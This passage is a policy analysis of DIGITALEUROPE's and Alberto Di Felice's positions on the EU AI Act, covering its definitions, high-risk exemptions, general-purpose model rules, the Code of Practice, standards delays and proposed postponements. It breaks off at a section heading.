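# Alberto Di Felice and DIGITALEUROPE on the EU AI Act

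## Who is Alberto Di Felice, and for whom does he speak?

Alberto Di Felice is Policy and Legal Counsel at DIGITALEUROPE, the Brussels trade association that represents the digital industry to EU institutions. DIGITALEUROPE lists him as a contact on major papers about the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, from the final negotiations in 2023 to the 2026 campaign to amend it. He has said little about the Act publicly under his own name, and he matters to its history because of where he works. The association was involved before the Commission proposed the Act, having taken part in the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI (DIGITALEUROPE, 2021).

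Di Felice came to AI from telecoms and privacy. According to the European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile*, he studied law and European studies at the Italian universities of Teramo and Trento, and has a master's in diplomacy from Milan's Institute for International Political Studies. He spent seven years at the mobile technology company Qualcomm, working on privacy, telecoms regulation and newer fields such as connected cars, and joined DIGITALEUROPE in February 2018. ITIF's *Alberto Di Felice*, an undated page from a Washington think tank, lists him as Senior Policy Manager. By September 2020, when he appeared at a meeting of the Brussels economics institute Bruegel, he was Director for Infrastructure, Privacy and Security. Bruegel's *Alberto di Felice* lists his responsibilities as data protection, cybersecurity and telecoms, but not AI. He later took charge of the association's AI work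 as well.

He was still a director in October 2023, but by June 2025 he had become Policy and Legal Counsel. According to the European Internet Forum, he forecasts and analyses new legislation for all the policy teams and is responsible for the quality of everything they publish. He is also the association's data protection and antitrust compliance officer. Trade associations regularly bring competitors together, so someone has to monitor what they discuss. The latest dated documents that give his title appear to be two from February 2026, and it is unconfirmed whether he still held the post at the end of that year.

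### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do. It bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. It allows high-risk systems on the market only if they meet requirements such as risk management, documentation and human oversight.

A system can become high-risk in two ways. The first is through the existing EU product safety laws listed in Annex I. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital simplification package* (2025) explains the annex's two sections. For products under Section A, including machinery, medical devices and radio equipment, the Act applies directly, alongside the product's own law. For those under Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the requirements apply only once the Commission has written them into the product's own rules. The second way is through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as hiring, credit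 and policing. A system with a listed use can still be exempt from high-risk status, for example if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task.

Separate transparency duties cover chatbots and deepfakes. Another set of rules covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and are built into other firms' products. Duties fall mainly on the provider, who develops a system or model and puts it on the market, and on the deployer, who uses it professionally. The law firm Cooley (2025) also counts importers, distributors and product manufacturers among those who must comply.

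The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* gives February 2025 for the bans, August 2025 for general-purpose models and August 2026 as the original date for the Annex III requirements. The AI omnibus, an amending regulation that received final Council approval in June 2026, changed that timetable.

### Who belongs to DIGITALEUROPE, and who pays

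DIGITALEUROPE's members are companies and national trade associations. *AI Act trilogues* (2023), its paper for the closed negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission, listed 105 corporations and 41 national associations as members. The corporations included Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, TikTok and Huawei, as well as Airbus, Bosch, Siemens, Bayer, Roche and Banco Santander. The associations included Germany's bitkom and ZVEI, France's numeum and Britain's techUK. By February 2026, membership had grown to 120 companies and 43 associations.

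DIGITALEUROPE usually gives a much larger number. In June 2025 it said that its membership represented over 45,000 businesses; eight months later, its *AI omnibus* (2026) gave the figure as over 56,000. Since only 120 companies are direct members, nearly all of those businesses must belong through a national association, and few of them can have contributed to a paper on the AI Act. A fresh count by the national associations may explain more of the rise than recruitment does, since DIGITALEUROPE was already using the figure of 45,000 in October 2023 and counted 14 new members in the whole of 2025.

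DIGITALEUROPE gets most of its money from its corporate members. Its *Memorandum* (2025), a note asking members to approve the 2026 budget, forecast income of about €10.1 million, including €7.4 million in membership fees. Most of the rest was expected to come from externally funded projects and sponsorship. Planned spending was €10.8 million, including €8.5 million for staff. The note also set aside €110,000 in case two full memberships went unpaid, which implies a fee of about €55,000 each. If 120 companies each pay that much, they provide close to nine-tenths of the fee income, even though nearly all of the 56,000 businesses come through the national associations.

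These figures cover the whole organisation, including events and EU projects, so they differ from the lobbying costs that organisations declare in the EU Transparency Register, the public database of those who seek to influence EU policy. The Brussels Times' *Big tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report* places DIGITALEUROPE among the digital sector's ten biggest spenders on lobbying, along with Meta, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon.

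### From members' wishes to a position paper

A trade association's position is a negotiated text. Members first decide what the staff should work on. In the survey for 2026, 138 members (86%) responded, and their top priority was the EU's digital simplification package, which covers AI, data and cybersecurity, with 87 top-tier votes. Implementing the AI Act came second with 66. The association then develops its positions collectively, with one vote per member. The staff have a direct reason to satisfy the members because their performance, DIGITALEUROPE wrote in the budget note, "continues to be tied to member assessments of our policy impact".

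DIGITALEUROPE has an elected and salaried leadership above its staff. Its *The Executive Brief* (2025) lists Peter Weckesser of Schneider Electric as President, Doris Pold of the Estonian association ITL as Vice-President and Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl as Director General. Bonefeld-Dahl is the organisation's public voice and was still giving interviews in that role in October 2026, as Tech.eu's *DIGITALEUROPE* (2026) shows.

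Di Felice's name in a paper's contact list does not show that he drafted a given sentence, or that he would defend it as his own opinion. The papers of October 2023, June 2025 and February 2026 each list the same three contacts: Julien Chasserieau, Bianca Manelli and, last, Di Felice. Chasserieau and Manelli had AI in their job titles and he did not, so the order probably reflects who handled the file from day to day rather than rank. In 2023 he was the only director of the three. In 2025 and 2026 he was responsible for the quality of all policy papers, so he presumably read the AI papers closely and could change them. He is the first contact on the press release that went out with the February 2026 papers, DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Act delay is not enough* (2026), but both quotations in it are from Bonefeld-Dahl.

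### His own words on the Act

The best record of what Di Felice himself thought dates from November 2022, when Parliament was still working through more than 3,300 amendments to the bill. He spoke that month on a panel called "The AI Act: The State of The Art" at the Brussels congress of the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), which certifies data protection specialists. Bracy quoted him around that time in *A look at European Parliament's AI Act negotiations*, probably from the panel.

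He made three points. First, he objected to the way the bill merged product safety with the protection of fundamental rights. The bill classed lifts as high-risk, he said, although they pose no high risk to anybody's fundamental rights. The example is a little unfair, since a failing lift can kill, and the high-risk category was meant to cover safety as well as rights. But it is odd that a machine and a hiring tool must meet the same requirements. Kai Zenner, who ran the office of the German MEP Axel Voss, voiced a similar worry about AI-guided eye surgery, where a doctor's intervention might do harm.

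His second point was that the technical standards, which turn a law's general requirements into something an engineer can follow, did not exist. "They're being developed while we're writing the law," he said. Companies would have two years to comply after adoption, and he predicted that "in two years, there's going to be zero harmonized standards". This argument later became the core of DIGITALEUROPE's case for delay.

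The third was about regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a system under an authority's supervision. Di Felice called them a relatively neglected part of the proposal and wanted more protection from liability for firms that use them. He said a company that exposes itself to a regulator may ask the regulator to "at least be kind to me".

IAPP's *Alberto Di Felice* lists two further appearances. One was on a panel about the progress of the AI Act at the 2023 congress, which took place in Brussels on 15 and 16 November according to Sidley's *Insights from the IAPP Europe Data Protection Congress* (2023). The other was at a meeting in Brussels on 30 November 2023 comparing AI regulation in the EU, the UK, the United States and China. No account of his remarks at either event has been found, nor has any signed article or parliamentary testimony by him on the Act.

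### The charge of speaking for Big Tech

Critics of industry lobbying in Brussels have long argued that the largest technology companies drown out everyone else, partly through associations such as DIGITALEUROPE. *It's always sunny in Silicon Valley* (Kergueno, 2018), an early count for Transparency International EU, covered 4,342 lobby meetings that the Commission had published for its two digital portfolios. It found that these meetings were skewed more towards corporate lobbyists than those of any other portfolio.

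The more recent figures come from two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which analysed the Transparency Register. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025) reports their finding that the digital industry's annual lobbying spending rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* adds that the groups put the number of full-time lobbyists at 890, up from 699 in 2023. Technology companies declared 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of Parliament in the first half of 2025, and AI rules were often on the agenda.

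These numbers are self-reported by lobbyists. The two groups know this and have called for a legally binding register so that authorities could punish inaccurate entries (Euronews, 2025). The totals also cover all digital policy, from consumer law to telecoms. They show that the industry can afford to be heard far more often than its critics, but not whose wishes a particular DIGITALEUROPE paper reflects.

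Corporate Europe Observatory took up that narrower question in a publication on how "Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights". The Business and Human Rights Centre, a non-profit that invites companies to answer such allegations, asked the association to respond. DIGITALEUROPE (2026) replied as an organisation on 23 February 2026; Di Felice does not appear to have replied in person. It said it was incorrect to describe the association as mainly a Big Tech body. It said that large technology firms are a small part of the membership, that every corporate member pays the same fee, and that each member has one vote. It added that its work on the AI omnibus mainly concerned problems faced by machinery makers, health technology firms, energy operators and cybersecurity companies.

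The budget partly supports this. If fees were equal, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together would pay about €275,000 a year, under 4% of the fee income, and cast five of some 160 votes. Big Tech's share would be larger if the term also covered Nvidia, Oracle, Intel, TikTok and Samsung, which were on the 2023 list too. The voting rule also favours companies over the wider business base that the association cites, because a single corporation has the same vote as a national federation, which represents more than a thousand firms on average. Fees and votes also don't show who supplies the experts and the draft wording, and a company with a large Brussels office can supply plenty of both.

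A better test is who gains from each demand. DIGITALEUROPE wants to move machinery and radio equipment from Section A to Section B of Annex I, which would mainly help manufacturers, many of them European. In June 2025 it proposed exempting general-purpose models already on the market unless their developers change them significantly, which would mainly help the few companies that build such models. Its resistance in 2023 to strict rules for what were then called foundation models also mainly helped those companies. Both kinds of demand appear in the same papers, which carry the same three names.

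## Which AI did DIGITALEUROPE think the Act should regulate?

DIGITALEUROPE wanted the AI Act to regulate what people do with AI rather than the technology itself. On this view, software that rejects job applicants needs strict rules because a wrong decision can deprive someone of a living, while similar software that recommends films does not. The association backed this approach in its first response to the bill, in August 2021. Bonefeld-Dahl restated it in *A milestone agreement, but at what cost?* (2023), DIGITALEUROPE's reaction to the final political deal, saying the rules should be "based on the uses of AI, not the technology itself".

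The three papers that list Di Felice as a contact apply the principle in detail. The August 2021 findings and *The AI Act* (2022), a joint statement by DIGITALEUROPE and its national associations, list only Chasserieau as a contact and do not mention Di Felice. DIGITALEUROPE's open letter of November 2023, which Bonefeld-Dahl signed, does not mention him either.

### What counts as AI

The Commission's bill of April 2021 defined an AI system as software that uses any technique on an attached list to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, for goals that people have set. The list included machine learning, but also logic-based approaches, statistical methods, search and optimisation.

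DIGITALEUROPE called this definition "too wide". Much ordinary software contains a statistical formula or a search routine, so companies would have had to check whether the law covered programs that nobody thought of as AI. The criticism of the wording was fair, but the consequences would have been milder than the association implied. Most of the bill's duties concerned high-risk uses, so a firm that planned its deliveries with an optimisation formula would have had little to do beyond that check.

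DIGITALEUROPE proposed that the definition cover only algorithms and techniques that might pose a high risk, for instance because they keep evolving. This fitted badly with its own principle of regulating uses, because it sorted AI by technology to get a narrower law. A simple scoring formula can deny someone a loan just as a neural network can, so a law about uses ought to cover both.

By October 2023 DIGITALEUROPE was asking instead for a definition in line with those used by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, and NIST, the US standards institute. It also liked the Council's references to autonomy, which helped separate AI from merely advanced software. The adopted text is close to this. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions,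 content, recommendations or decisions. The list of techniques is gone, and a recital, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. DIGITALEUROPE can't take much credit for the change because, as it acknowledged at the time, Parliament and Council were already trying to follow the international definitions.

### The high-risk list and its exemption

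DIGITALEUROPE supported a detailed list of high-risk uses because a company could look up its own product. In 2021 it asked for narrower entries, saying that the one on managing critical infrastructure could cover an AI tool for running an office. It also wanted evidence and early consultation before uses were added to the list.

Under the 2021 bill, a system with a listed use was high-risk even if it played only a small part in a decision. The Council proposed excluding systems whose output was "purely accessory" to the decision, and Parliament proposed treating systems as high-risk only if they posed a "significant risk". Under DIGITALEUROPE's proposal, a system would be high-risk only if it met two conditions. It had to pose a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, and it had to make decisions itself or materially influence them in a way that reduced a person's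 autonomy.

The institutions also had to decide who would check a provider's claim to be exempt. Parliament wanted providers to notify the authorities, who would have three months to object. DIGITALEUROPE expected this to lead to hundreds of notifications a month and delays of up to a year. It proposed that providers instead document their reasoning and produce it on request.

The final Act mostly follows that proposal. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The system must also do at least one of four things:

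- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing them unless a person reviews the result
- carry out a preparatory task.

A system that profiles people stays high-risk whatever else it does. Providers make the assessment themselves and document it. They don't need to wait for approval, but they must register the system in an EU database. In June 2025 DIGITALEUROPE asked to end registration too, and the Commission's omnibus proposal that November would drop it for exempt systems.

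Suppose a company receives 500 applications for a job and buys software that ranks them. Screening applications was on the 2021 list, so the software would have been high-risk with no exemption. Under the association's 2023 test, the vendor could have argued that a recruiter still makes the choice and keeps full autonomy. That argument would be weak if the recruiter read only the top 20 CVs, but the vendor would have been the first to assess it. The final Act leaves much less room for the argument. Filtering applications is still on the list, and software that scores people on their likely performance at work can't use the exemption because it profiles them. A tool that only copies dates and qualifications into a standard form probably can.

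A third kind of tool might discard every CV that lacks a keyword chosen by the recruiter. The 2021 definition could have covered this tool because it included logic-based techniques. The final definition probably does not, because the tool only follows a rule that a person wrote. Such a filter can reject good candidates more arbitrarily than a trained model would, so its likely exclusion is a drawback of the narrower definition, although discrimination and data protection law still apply to it.

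Harder cases will depend on how the authorities read Article 6(3). The Commission had to give companies guidelines by 2 February 2026 and released a draft on 19 May, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not strictly binding, but Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, expect them to influence regulators.

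The association applied the same reasoning to the Act's bans. In 2023 it objected that Parliament's ban on emotion recognition would stop useful applications, such as detecting fatigue in pilots and drivers. The final Act bans the practice only in workplaces and education, allows it there for medical or safety reasons, and does not treat fatigue as an emotion. Regulating by use works well here, because it lets an employer use a camera to notice that a driver is falling asleep but not to track the mood of office staff.

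### The 2023 fight over foundation models

Foundation models, which the final Act calls general-purpose AI models, were much harder to fit into a law about uses. A model such as GPT-4 has no single use, so a law that covered only uses would place no duties on the model's developer until another firm built the model into, say, a hiring tool. Most of the duties would then fall on that firm.

The 2021 bill did not deal with such models specifically. In May 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, Parliament's committees added duties for the models' providers, whatever the models were used for. DIGITALEUROPE was relaxed at first. In its *Reaction to the AI Act vote in committee* (2023), Bonefeld-Dahl said that at first glance the text "strikes a good balance".

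The trilogue paper of October 2023 was far more critical. Parliament's duties included risk management, data governance, cybersecurity, energy-efficient design and disclosure of copyrighted training material. DIGITALEUROPE thought most of them risked being disproportionate, and pointed out that the Commission's impact assessment had never examined rules for general-purpose AI. Any duties, it said, should be "high-level, indicative" and limited to risks that a developer can address while designing the model. Instead of strict binding rules it proposed that:

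- developers give documentation and other information to the firms that build on their models
- the parties divide the remaining compliance work by contract
- policymakers encourage developers to invest in good practice and publish what they learn.

It also wanted to exempt open-source foundation models, with minimal conditions for those who release them.

Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) recounts that negotiations broke down on 10 November, when Germany, France and Italy refused to accept tighter regulation of foundation models. Ten days later the three governments called for "mandatory self regulation" through codes of conduct, according to ITPro's *European AI startups risk being "regulated out of existence"*. On 23 November, DIGITALEUROPE and its national associations backed the governments in an open letter with 33 signatories, *Let's give AI in Europe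 a fighting chance* (2023). The signatories supported limiting the rules for foundation models to "transparency standards" and warned against regulating young European developers "out of existence". They also argued that nobody could measure whether a model was "very capable" or "high-impact".

Centre for Future Generations' *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future* argued against exempting the models, because this would leave everyday applications and smaller businesses under government regulation while the handful of large companies that develop the models regulated themselves. Many small firms, whose compliance costs DIGITALEUROPE's letter cited, build on other companies' models and would have carried the regulatory burden.

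Suppose a startup builds a medical advice service on a licensed model and finds that the model gives wrong doses for patients with kidney disease. The startup can test the answers, block certain questions and add warnings. But it usually can't see the training data or correct the model itself, and a new version from the supplier may undo its fixes. Documentation helps only if the supplier has run the relevant tests. Freedom of contract helps little when a ten-person company is negotiating with one of the largest companies in the world.

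DIGITALEUROPE reasonably argued that a developer can't foresee every product others will build, and that a customer service chatbot needs different safeguards from a diagnostic tool. This supports dividing the work, but it doesn't justify asking the developer for little more than information. The developer should test and correct what only it can access, while the downstream firm handles the particular use.

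The deal of December 2023 did divide the work, as Genna (2024) explains in *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. It must also give information to firms that build on the model and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Some models have systemic risk, meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market or society. Their providers must also evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. Free and open-source models get lighter treatment, but those with systemic risk get no relief from the basic duties.

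The law presumes that a model belongs in the stricter group if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. The Commission can also designate models below that line, and a provider above it can contest the presumption. Genna considers the underlying definition circular because it identifies high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. This partly supports the November letter. Training compute is easy to count but only a rough guide to what a model can do. By June 2025 DIGITALEUROPE itself was calling it "a useful first filter", though not one to rely on alone.

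Bonefeld-Dahl exaggerated in saying of the deal that a "last-minute attempt to regulate foundation models" had turned the risk-based approach on its head. Parliament's committees had voted for such rules seven months earlier, and DIGITALEUROPE had criticised them at length in October. Apart from copyright, the basic duties in the deal were close to what the association had proposed. The extra duties for the most capable models did break with the association's principle, because they apply before anyone has chosen a use.

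### The Code of Practice

The Act states the duties for general-purpose models in broad terms and leaves the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice. Independent experts chosen by the Commission began work on the Code in July 2024. DIGITALEUROPE appears to have published no position on the drafts, which is surprising because it had fought hard over the rules behind them.

Many of its members did object to the third draft of the Code of Practice. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reported in April 2025 that twelve associations had written to the Commission about it. The copy of the letter in Confederation of Industry CZ's *A Code of Practice that works for Europe* (2025) has fifteen signatories. DIGITALEUROPE is not among them, but ten are on its 2023 membership list, including Bitkom and Numeum. The signatories called the draft "encouraging -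 but still insufficient" and asked for lighter reporting and more certainty for firms that modify models. DIGITALEUROPE also did not sign a second industry letter in May, EuroISPA's *Putting Simplification into Action* (2025), which objected to compulsory outside involvement in risk assessments.

The most detailed objections came from eight associations in Central and Eastern Europe, four of them on the same membership list. In a letter that Confederation of Industry CZ published alongside the first, they argued that developers could not assess the risk of "harmful manipulation" in a model on its own. They also opposed any duty to assess models in light of the systems others would build from them. If both objections had succeeded, developers would have had no stage at which to test for manipulation.

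Some members of Parliament thought the draft had already conceded too much. Seven who had negotiated the Act complained to Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Civil society groups made the same complaint in a letter published by the digital rights organisation CDT (2025), adding that the draft left basic protections for children unresolved.

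The Commission received the final code on 10 July 2025. It has 40 measures in three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the chapter on safety and security is only for providers of the most advanced ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). One copyright measure commits signatories to obey robots.txt, a file listing the pages that a website's owner doesn't want automated crawlers to visit. Marcelin and Apraxine report in *The European Union's AI code of practice* (2025) that some large technology companies still thought the code went beyond the Act, others welcomed the changes, and rights-holders remained dissatisfied. The co-chairs of Parliament's working group on the Act welcomed the code's completion. Meta, a DIGITALEUROPE member, refused to sign, so it must show in some other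 way that it complies with the Act.

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until August 2026. It can now act against providers of newer models, and from August 2027 it will also be able to act against providers of models that were on the market before the duties began. Whether the Office had opened a formal case by late 2026 is unconfirmed.

### When does a firm that adapts a model become its provider?

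Companies often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data. An insurer might do this to make a general model more accurate at reading claims. The Act did not say clearly whether the insurer would then become a model provider, with a provider's duties. In June 2025 DIGITALEUROPE asked for a rule making the insurer a provider only if its changes were substantial and produced a new general-purpose model. This is one of the association's better requests, because the insurer has a single, known use in mind. Making it document the whole model would add little, since it knows little about how the developer built it.

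The Commission did much of this in its guidelines of July 2025. They generally presume that a modification is significant, and that the firm making it becomes a new provider, when it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the insurer would have to use more than 10^25, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes. If the firm doesn't know the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 for a high-impact model and a third of 10^23 for any other, as Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. Few modifications currently reach these levels.

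The compute rule gives fine-tuners most of the protection that DIGITALEUROPE wanted, but it is based on how much compute a modification uses rather than how it changes the model. Heavy training that makes a model more specialised could still exceed the threshold, while a change that strips out safeguards using little compute would stay below it. The association had also wanted the rule in the law itself, because the Commission can revise its guidelines. It did not repeat the request in February 2026, and the AI omnibus appears to have left the matter to the guidelines.

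### Should the AI Office be independent?

The AI Office is part of DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital policy department. It helps write the detailed rules, interprets them and investigates companies that may have broken them. DIGITALEUROPE argued in June 2025 that this created a conflict of interest and exposed enforcement to political pressure. The group wanted an independent body with supervisory powers across the EU, and cited Britain's AI Safety Institute, which is separate from the regulators there.

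The concern is legitimate, since the Commission also wants to attract AI investment and negotiates with governments that defend their own AI companies. The comparison with the British institute is weaker, because that institute tests models and does not punish anyone. DIGITALEUROPE also asked for an Industry Advisory Council that the new body would have to consult. A regulator would look less impartial if it had a formal duty to consult the companies it supervises and no matching council for anyone else. The association answered that the Act already provides for a broader advisory forum, in which it expected industry to have few seats.

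The Commission's omnibus proposal extended the Office's enforcement role over AI systems based on general-purpose models, and made it possible for the Commission to supervise AI within very large online platforms and search engines. It did not make the Office independent. DIGITALEUROPE replied in February 2026 that central supervision could make enforcement more consistent, but that it made independence more necessary. According to *Digital Omnibus On AI* (De Smedt, 2026), the provisional deal of May 2026 kept the stronger powers. The deal appears to have left the Office inside the Commission. DIGITALEUROPE's response to the deal discussed machinery and medical devices but did not mention the Office.

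## Why did DIGITALEUROPE ask for a delay, and what did it get?

DIGITALEUROPE got more of what it wanted on timing than on the AI Office. It argued that the high-risk requirements should not apply until technical standards for meeting them were available, and Parliament and the Council eventually postponed those requirements by 12 to 16 months. They did not adopt the association's original proposal, which would have tied each requirement to its own standard.

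### How a harmonised standard comes about

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are general. For example, a provider must give its system an appropriate level of accuracy and cybersecurity, but the Act doesn't set a maximum error rate for a CV-ranking tool or list the attacks it must withstand. The Act follows the approach the EU has used for product legislation since 1985, in which the law sets essential requirements and leaves the technical detail to European standards.

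The European Commission described the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. For AI it works like this:

1. The Commission sends the standards organisations a formal request. It did so in 2023 and replaced the request in 2025, once the Act was final.
2. Experts write a draft in JTC 21, a committee that CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations made up of national standards bodies, set up in June 2021. Commission officials attend and advise on the law, but they don't draft or vote.
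3. The draft goes to a public enquiry, where outsiders can comment, and then normally to a formal vote.
4. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, and the Commission checks it against the Act.
5. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.

A standard creates a presumption of conformity only once it is cited. If an authority doubts the security of a CV-ranking tool, a vendor that has followed a cited cybersecurity standard can point to it, and the authority then has to show what is wrong. Without such a standard, the vendor has to choose its own tests and convince the authority that they are enough. This is harder for a small firm with no compliance department.

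Standards also determine who checks some products. Certain EU product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have followed harmonised standards. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final text of the AI omnibus, lets manufacturers keep this option for products containing high-risk AI only if they have also followed harmonised standards, or common specifications, that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before sale.

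### Why the standards were late

The standards were due by August 2025. That April, CEN and CENELEC admitted that the work would run into 2026, as Kroet reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*. In June, DIGITALEUROPE cited internal JTC 21 estimates that the first standards might not be ready before mid-2026 and that the full set might not be ready before December 2026. By February 2026, DIGITALEUROPE expected only a few standards to be ready by mid-2026 and expected several others to arrive in late 2026 or 2027.

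One cause was that JTC 21 could not simply adopt existing international standards. Bonefeld-Dahl had hoped in March 2024 that these would speed up the work. In DIGITALEUROPE's *We have a European AI rulebook. What do companies do now?* (2024), she counted more than 100 global technology standards that the EU could use instead of "starting from scratch". But the Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and found that its concept of risk and its aim differed too much from the Act's. By June 2025 DIGITALEUROPE had accepted that JTC 21 would often have to start from scratch.

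In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and criticised their level of detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up work on delayed standards. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would still receive the drafts for final comments. If the public enquiry on a draft was positive, the standard would skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would address any comments in the next version. The boards wanted the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

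Within days, leaders of several of the standards projects objected that handing drafts to handpicked experts broke the organisations' own rules and the core principles of standardisation, as MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reports. They had a point, since a standard could now be published with faults that critics had already identified. The boards chose speed over agreement and called the measure exceptional and temporary.

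The first standard for the Act, EN 18286 on quality management, came out in July 2026. It sets out how providers should organise the development, documentation and maintenance of their systems, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a clearer route to compliance with Article 17. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, and it appears to be the only AI Act standard cited there so far. The cybersecurity standard went to public enquiry in May, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives 12 January 2027 as its planned publication date. The Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité lists 18 published JTC 21 standards and 35 in development, but the 18 include technical reports and a standard on the skills of AI ethicists.

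Di Felice's 2022 forecast of "zero harmonized standards" after two years was narrowly correct. On 2 August 2026, two years after the Act entered into force, EN 18286 had been published, but the Commission had not yet cited it.

### The 12-month rule

In the June 2025 paper that names Di Felice as a contact, DIGITALEUROPE proposed that wherever a harmonised standard was in preparation, the matching requirement should apply only 12 months after the standard's publication. In the paper's example, if a standard became available on 2 July 2026, the requirement would apply from 2 July 2027. Companies would use the year to adapt their products and train their staff.

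The association pointed out that the EU had postponed its medical devices law by a year in 2020 and extended deadlines several times since. It preferred an automatic rule to a series of emergency delays.

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, ten days after the date in the example. Under the rule, providers would need a quality management system from 12 July 2027. The paper didn't say whether the year ran from publication or from citation, but in February 2026 DIGITALEUROPE wrote that industry needs at least 12 months after citation. Counting from citation would give 14 October 2027. Both dates are earlier than 2 December 2027, when the requirement will start to apply to Annex III systems.

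The rule would have applied the cybersecurity requirement later than the final law does. If the standard comes out on 12 January 2027 as planned, the requirement would apply from 12 January 2028. If the year instead runs from when the Commission cites the standard, and that takes three months, as it did with EN 18286, the requirement would apply from April 2028.

The requirements would therefore have started to apply one at a time. A provider would have needed a quality management system months before it had to protect its product against attack, although that system is mainly meant to organise compliance with the other requirements. The paper proposed no final deadline, so if JTC 21 never finished a standard, the matching requirement would never have applied.

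### Could companies comply without standards?

Harmonised standards are voluntary, and DIGITALEUROPE conceded in a footnote to the June 2025 paper that companies can show compliance in other ways when no standards exist. But in February 2026 it wrote that "compliance is not realistically possible" without standards, guidance and working authorities.

That was an exaggeration for most Annex III systems. Only the biometric ones may need a notified body, so the vendor of a CV-ranking tool checks its own product whether or not a standard exists. Without a standard, the vendor can still measure how often the tool makes mistakes, look for bias against women or older applicants, keep records and make sure that a recruiter can overrule the ranking, but it can't be certain that an authority will accept this work as sufficient.

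The argument is stronger for manufacturers that want to assess their own products, because they lose that option without standards or common specifications. DIGITALEUROPE was also right that the authorities were not ready. Member states had to designate them by August 2025, but only a limited number had finished by February 2026. Without an authority, a company has nobody to ask when the law is unclear, although it is also unlikely to be fined. These problems justified a limited delay, or lenient enforcement in the first year, but not an indefinite delay.

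### Who would control the starting date?

DIGITALEUROPE also wanted to delete Article 41 of the Act, which lets the Commission adopt common specifications when harmonised standards are missing, late or inadequate. These specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as the standards. The association argued that even the possibility of such rules discouraged companies from investing in standards work. It is at least as likely to encourage them, because a company that prefers JTC 21's rules has more reason to help finish them if the Commission might otherwise write its own.

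Deleting the article would also have hurt some of the association's members. A manufacturer that wanted to avoid a notified body could no longer have relied on common specifications while it waited for the standards. DIGITALEUROPE acknowledged that alternative ways of showing compliance can be more burdensome than common specifications.

The bigger problem was that the two proposals together would have let a standards committee decide when the law began, and the Commission could not have stepped in. Industry experts sit on that committee, and some of their employers gain from delay. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work. The Commission replied that industry reasonably had a central role, because the work needs technical expertise and companies are the main users of standards. It also cited a JTC 21 survey in which civil society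 organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the experts.

Outsiders can't properly check either claim, because the Commission has no official figures and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them. On 27 November 2026 Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

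No evidence has emerged that companies deliberately held the standards back. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group that produced EN 18286, and the faults officials found in the drafts are enough to explain much of the delay. But a rule on starting dates has to work even when some participants would benefit from delay, and this one would have rewarded them for going slowly.

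The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications at that stage, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. In February 2026, DIGITALEUROPE again asked for Article 41 to be deleted, but Parliament and Council kept it.

### The "stop the clock" dispute

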